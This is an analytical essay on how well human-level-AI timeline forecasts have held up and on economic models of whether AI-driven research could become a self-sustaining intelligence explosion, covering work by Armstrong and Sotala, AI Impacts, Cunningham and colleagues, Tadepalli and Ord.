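Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala argued that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions do not come from the training. The disagreement means that many of the dates are wrong, but Muehlhauser quotes Katja Grace's reply that the predictions as a whole could still be informative. For example, experts could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away, and they did not.

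Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. A date that far ahead lets researchers claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33, so more than a third of all the predictions fell in that range. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert result weak evidence for the joke, but were more worried that the expert and non-expert predictions followed such similar patterns. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed also followed a similar pattern.

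Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular claim that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017), whereas the law implies that older people expect much shorter waits.

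The Maes-Garreau law began with predictions about copying minds into computers rather than about human-level AI. Pattie Maes of MIT collected public forecasts of when people would be able to copy their own minds and found that the dates matched the years when the forecasters would turn 70, but nobody kept her data. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying a mind might save its owner from death, while human-level AI would not necessarily save anyone, so wishful thinking could affect forecasts of mind copying more.

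### When to trust an expert

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results before they looked at the data. Psychologists had found that experts do best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and analyse it objectively and, above all, when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 could work in the field for 28 years without learning whether the date was right. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clear point in the AI forecasters' favour, which was that everyone expects some errors.

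Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by dividing the problem into parts, making interim predictions they can check, or writing down their criteria as a simple model. In other fields, such models often predict better than the experts who supplied the criteria. Kurzweil and Hanson had used some of these methods, but a "surprisingly large number" of forecasters had not. Armstrong and Sotala cited Good's 1962 article as an example of a prediction based simply on the author's feelings.

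Experts also predict some kinds of work better than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which needs time and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. Video game studios usually predict release dates reasonably well, even though making a game takes creativity. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This assumption treats AI as pure grind, and the forecasters seldom explained why it would need no new insight.

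Armstrong and Sotala suggested testing models that extrapolate history by imagining that some event the model ignores had gone differently, and asking whether the model's prediction would still hold. Moore's law did fairly well, since it seemed to need only a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's series of growth modes did worse. If the industrial revolution depended on a historical accident, for instance, forecasters can learn little from its date about when the next transition is due. The test makes clear what else someone who accepts Hanson's model has to believe, though it can't show which account of history is correct.

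### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column showing who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. The label "expert authority" meant that the person had relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, either their own or someone else's. Sixty-two predictions had this label, the same as the supposed number of expert predictions.

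An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who cited researchers could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the test. Armstrong supplied new figures using AI Impacts' four groups:

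| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All | 36 per cent | 22 per cent |

These groups appear to differ, but they are very small, with only 13 predictions by AGI researchers in AI Impacts' version of the dataset. The differences also don't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know something that other AI researchers don't, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the second explanation and treats the roughly two-decade gap between the median predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on the resulting bias.

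Sotala maintained that the broader conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research gave reasons to expect poor performance. His points about disagreement and psychology are sound, but the failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because only predictions with early dates can be checked so far.

### Why failed predictions look short

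Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year groups and one of the 30-year groups have. Half of the failed predictions are then 10-year ones, compared with a third of all predictions. A collection of failed predictions will usually contain too many short ones, even if the way people make predictions hasn't changed.

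Armstrong and Sotala had inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones, because the failed predictions resembled the whole set. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts used an example to reject this inference. Failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the rest, so a close match suggests that forecasting habits had changed.

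When AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, however, it found little difference in how far ahead people placed AI. The exception was six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is one in 64. But the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll, which had about ten times as many respondents, was 50 years, so the famous early optimists were apparently not typical of their field.

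Muehlhauser noticed that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. Forecasters who keep saying "20 years" may be ignoring the evidence, as the joke implies, but a sensible forecaster can also keep giving that answer. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, will always put the median about 20 years ahead. Their mistake, if there is one, is not revising that 3.4 per cent in light of what happens in the meantime.

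### Predictions that never reached the database

People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. The way researchers collect predictions can add to this bias toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether, by 2029, a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. The original database included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no".

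AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results listed as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 predictions to 65, but the median date under Armstrong's rule was still 2030. To estimate the remaining bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey medians were later by roughly a decade or less.

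The predictions also came from a narrow circle. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a later AI Impacts collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and influence one another, so 65 predictions provide much less evidence than 65 independent ones would.

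### Good, Yudkowsky and Vinge

Individual forecasts are also hard to score. Good's machine did not appear by 2000, but he had called it only "more probable than not", and someone who is 55 per cent sure of each prediction should be wrong 45 per cent of the time. One failure is therefore weak evidence about his judgement, though his guess of 1978 was further off.

In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that the singularity would occur in 2021. He later disowned the prediction, and 2021 passed without a singularity. Anyone compiling a forecaster's track record has to decide whether to count every prediction the person published or only those they still defended when the date arrived.

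Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The first half of that forecast was right, and the second has about four years left. Armstrong's midpoint rule would reduce the range to the single year 2017, so anyone scoring the forecast today would wrongly count it as a failure. Because the range spans 25 years, a success would be less impressive than if Vinge had named one year.

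### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters now make many predictions that come due within a year or two, which gives them some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and reached a similar conclusion. The general public and forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Developments the company heads expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd included his own forecasts, which were also too slow.

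The errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest. Respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, predicting 88 per cent when the best system reached 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has been graded in the most detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but SWE-bench scores were far behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise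 from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year. It rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

The overall grade depends on how the graders average the results. They gave equal weight to broad categories, but the mean of the individual predictions would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. One important measure was the length of programming task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time. It grew at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph originally published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the forecasters' own model, it grew at 104 per cent of the predicted pace. A note added to the grading in July raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent as more data arrived.

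Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65 per cent figure to update the scenario's dates. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they calculated that the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. That calculation was soon out of date, because in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. They did so partly because of new measurements and partly because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the length of task he thought a fully automated programmer must handle, from three years of human work to one.

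In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected, by 10 November, that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They were responding to an estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, made by METR, a group that tests AI systems. They calculated that if METR's estimate was right, the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

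The original forecast would not necessarily be wrong if the predicted event did not happen in 2027, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year but gave later median dates.

### From benchmarks to an explosion

A record of near-term forecasts can show who tends to overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress, which is a reason to adjust their next forecasts. The record provides less evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because an unexpectedly fast year raises most benchmark scores together. Someone who got 20 predictions right may have made one good guess about the general pace.

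Nobody has been able to check forecasts of how benchmark results translate into automated research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they did not know what length of task would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any finite length would. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He writes that from June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If he is right, a forecaster could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still predict automated research years too early.

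Even accurate forecasts of the pace of AI research would leave it uncertain whether an intelligence explosion was coming, because steady and explosive growth can look almost the same for a decade. A forecaster who predicted an explosion and one who did not could earn nearly identical scores over that time.

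## Measuring whether AI speeds up its own progress

Measuring how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next is a more direct test than scoring forecasts. Nobody had such data in 2013. By late 2026 researchers had enough for rough calculations. These suggest that AI is speeding up AI research more and more, but the effect is probably still too weak to sustain itself.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

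*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its intelligence to improve its algorithms or obtain more hardware, which makes it more intelligent, and then reinvest the gain. Its growth speeds up if the returns are high enough, but if they are low, each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. Chalmers's proportionality thesis concerns the same returns, but Yudkowsky wanted researchers to estimate them from evidence.

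He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood uranium well enough to calculate what would happen, but nobody understood intelligence that well.

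Yudkowsky described what low, moderate and high returns would look like. With low returns, millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy, and AI would hardly be worth building. With moderate returns, AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which he said was roughly Hanson's view. With high returns, one AI could improve itself enormously before anyone could build a new chip factory. He thought the evidence favoured high returns.

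People could read the evidence in different ways. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in rating, which suggests low returns, but their algorithms had recently improved much faster than their hardware, which suggests higher ones. Yudkowsky put most weight on human evolution, as he had in his debate with Hanson. Neither chess programs nor evolved brains designed their own successors, so none of these cases contains the feedback loop in question.

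Yudkowsky therefore proposed a research programme. Each side would first write its view as curves relating investment to results, and state which curves it thought history had ruled out. Someone would then put the curves into a common model, so that readers could see which assumptions led to which conclusions. In the last and hardest step, researchers would estimate probabilities across all the curves that still fitted the evidence. He expected this to produce a few crude answers, mostly yes or no, but thought early attempts would more probably end in "Dunno".

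He also thought that Good had set too strict a condition for an explosion by requiring a machine that surpasses people at everything. A machine that excelled at computer science could start one even if it was poor at persuading people. Researchers can therefore look for the beginning of an explosion in AI research alone.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a model that does much of what Yudkowsky had asked for. The nine economists and AI researchers start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. By one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the computing power needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by that factor.

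In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. An elasticity measures the strength of each link. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 1 per cent, the elasticities are 0.5 and 1. The strength of the loop is their product, 0.5, so one very weak link can make the loop weak even if the other is strong.

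Existing algorithms also affect later discoveries directly, because they can give researchers ideas or leave fewer easy improvements to find. Cunningham and colleagues add this direct effect to the strength of the loop. The total plays the role of the exponent φ in the growth models that Sandberg reviewed. If the total exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

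Two invented cases show how much depends on the total:

| | Weaker loop | Stronger loop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Percentage growth rate after efficiency doubles once | 13 per cent lower | 7 per cent higher |
| Percentage growth rate after ten doublings | a quarter of the original | twice the original |

With the weaker loop, doubling efficiency makes improvements arrive 1.74 times as fast. They would have to arrive twice as fast to keep the percentage growth rate steady, so the rate falls even though AI is helping. With the stronger loop, they arrive 2.14 times as fast, so the growth rate rises.

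The total can also change over time. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". An explosion is therefore not guaranteed if the total is above 1 this year, and could still happen later if it is below 1.

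Cunningham and colleagues also consider economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more revenue that companies can spend on chips and data to make their next systems more capable. These loops add to the total but work more slowly, so the researchers mostly left them out when they compared the model with data.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

To estimate whether AI progress already sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged their condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

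- how much extra research effort improves algorithms, after allowing for improvements getting harder to find
- how much better algorithms raise AI capability
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort

They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. For the effect of algorithms on capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to this index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort in turn, which works out at about 15 per cent per point. (This is a continuous rate. Compounded point by point, it is nearer 17 per cent.)

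Nobody has directly measured how much each point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from recent Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold.

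The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey in which people judged their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers produced estimates of only 1.4 to 2. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point. Research also needs computing power, so total research effort rises by a smaller percentage than staff productivity. If staff account for a third of the effort, a 9 per cent gain in their productivity raises the total by only about 3 per cent.

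Other errors could make the estimate too low. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the effect, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the first eight points had raised productivity by a third and the last eight had tripled it, the overall gain would still be fourfold, but the recent rate would be just under 15 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5 times a year, for small systems, to ten times a year. One estimate for the largest systems is 2.5 times a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and research inputs had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding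 by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research inputs are now growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. It is reasonable to conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain itself, but one better measurement could change that conclusion.

### What happens after full automation

Much of the recent debate concerns the return on research effort alone, which researchers call *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and nothing else limits it.

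Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared Ho and Whitfill's results with others, including those of Davidson and Houlden and of Erdil and colleagues:

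| Area | Estimated by | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. All the figures come from a period when people did most of the research, so applying them to research done by AI assumes that improvements will get harder to find at the same rate.

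Even if *r* is above 1, progress may not sustain itself today, because doubling algorithmic efficiency does not yet double research effort. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it raises research effort by a little under 50 per cent, so progress sustains itself today only if about 0.56 times *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.26, the result is 0.7, so progress would accelerate after full automation but does not sustain itself now. If *r* is 1.89, the result is just above 1, but only on the generous assumption that Claude makes staff four times as productive. If Claude only doubles their productivity, the result is about 0.5.

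These calculations also leave out possible improvements in how well AI systems think. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a model in which AI becomes more efficient describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each worker no cleverer than before. If real AI systems also became better thinkers, progress would be faster than such a model predicts.

### Five possible limits

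Chan and colleagues weighed five possible limits on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone: diminishing returns, computing power, data, tasks that resist automation, and slow training runs. They thought diminishing returns would probably not prevent such an explosion, based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, but acknowledged that those estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work, and some research has to happen in sequence.

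The effect of computing power is harder to judge. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and by one estimate OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full scale. But they can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do this better.

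A related problem is that some algorithms work well only in very large systems. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. With ten units of computing power, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. There is some evidence that recent progress has depended on scale in this way. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms because their companies kept buying more chips, and they might look for different ones if computing power stopped growing.

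Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to demonstrate tasks beyond human ability. In mathematics and programming, developers now let AI systems make many attempts and learn from those that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can change some code, run it and see whether it works better, but it suits biology less well because experiments are slow and expensive.

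Progress could therefore accelerate in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will become much better at improving algorithms while its wider economic usefulness grows slowly. Mathematics and software might change quickly, while work without clear right answers might change much less.

Tasks that resist automation might slow the rest of the research, because researchers can't finish a project until every part is done. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues showing that an explosion is still possible if automation of both software and hardware research spreads quickly enough. But they have no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks will matter. In interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers often named choosing good ideas as one such task.

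Finally, training a leading system can take three months or more, and having faster researchers does not by itself shorten that time. They could keep improving an existing system after its main training, or find ways to train the next one with less computation. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes like this would limit an intelligence explosion.

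### What companies have measured

AI companies have the best data on these questions but publish little of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. They also report that Claude carried out 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

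Neither number measures how fast research progresses. If AI takes over a quarter of a team's work and people do the rest at the same pace as before, the team can achieve at most a third more, because people still do three-quarters of the work on each project. The amount of code is an even less reliable guide, since writing code is only part of research and AI may write more than anyone needs. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this does not show that they made eight times as much progress.

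The 26 per cent figure covers more than programming. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. But the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks still need people.

Another measure concerns research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If this holds in everyday work, AI may soon take over choosing research ideas. But a choice between possible next steps is much easier to test than the ability to start a new field, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells AI.

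METR, an organisation outside the AI companies, measures AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes 50 per cent of the time. Time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. AI did not necessarily cause this acceleration, because companies were also using more computing power and hiring more staff. One analysis attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

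Time horizons will also become less informative as systems improve. METR's tasks take people up to 16 hours, and METR says it cannot reliably use them to measure longer horizons. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains a more basic problem by comparing time horizons with the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system goes from one mistake in 100 hours to one in 1,000, that average rises tenfold, but its reliability in any one hour rises only from about 99 to 99.9 per cent. Even a system with an infinite time horizon, which would never fail at tasks like those in the test, could be worse than a person at learning something new.

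Cunningham and colleagues list data that would be more useful. Companies could publish how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. They could also run randomised trials in which some teams get a more capable model than others. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help show whether computing power will become a bottleneck.

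### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli, whose paper appeared on 27 October 2026, thinks a single figure for *r* obscures the distinction between the number of researchers and their ability. Standard models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

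He therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough for an explosion. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot do new tasks, the work that only people can do delays everything else. Companies also have to spread the same computing power over more work if AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient.

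For each, he calculated a return that must exceed 1. AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he used METR's time horizons and estimated that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. Counting only growth from better software, he got a capability return of 3.45.

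Both estimates are above 1 but imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also leaves out companies' need for computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. His more useful result is that uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the outcome most. When he divided the simulations into fifths by the speed of that growth, none in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with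 85 per cent in the fastest. Yet his main estimate of efficiency growth comes from the prices of a few publicly available models over a short period.

His capability estimate has a different weakness. To work out how much research a longer time horizon would automate, he assumed that real research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as the 96 tasks he took from METR's tests. METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, not to represent a laboratory's workload. However, changing the assumed distribution had little effect on how often his simulations led to an explosion.

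Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining. They estimated how much AI helps research now, while he asked where current rates of improvement would eventually lead. AI could help too little today to make progress self-sustaining and still improve fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion later.

### Infinity, or years in months

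These researchers do not mean the same thing by an intelligence explosion:

| Source | Definition |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, compressing years of advances into months or less |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time |
| Tadepalli | Progress keeps accelerating through better software, without more computing power or human labour |

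In Tadepalli's model, his definition has the same consequences as Cunningham and colleagues', because any acceleration that sustains itself eventually reaches infinity. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this need not be true when AI improves in separate generations. Suppose each generation takes three months and raises capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after 15 months, and it remains finite after any number of generations. If the same growth happened continuously, capability would become infinite after three months.

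To reach infinity in a finite time, AI would have to pass through infinitely many generations, and these would have to shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Chalmers's extreme example, in which each generation takes half as long as the one before, meets this condition. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. Ord thinks each generation will always take some minimum time, as training runs do today. Growth would then accelerate as AI took over research, settle at a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off. He suggests that governments might require companies to report how long each generation takes. Fermi's reactor shows why this would be useful, since its reaction doubled in two minutes rather than a tenth of a second because some neutrons emerged after a delay.

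The growth to more than three million in 15 months would count as an explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Cunningham and colleagues. The opposite can also happen. With Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would eventually raise the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5 per cent. Progress would meet his definition from the start, but AI might take a very long time to compress years of progress into months.

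The difference also affects how people interpret the evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation when they write that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion. But the calculation concerns self-sustaining acceleration, which Chan and colleagues' definition does not require. If a company replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of AI copies, its research might suddenly run ten times as fast, then gradually slow down as ideas became harder to find. AI would have compressed years of progress into months even though the total in Cunningham and colleagues' model never exceeded 1.
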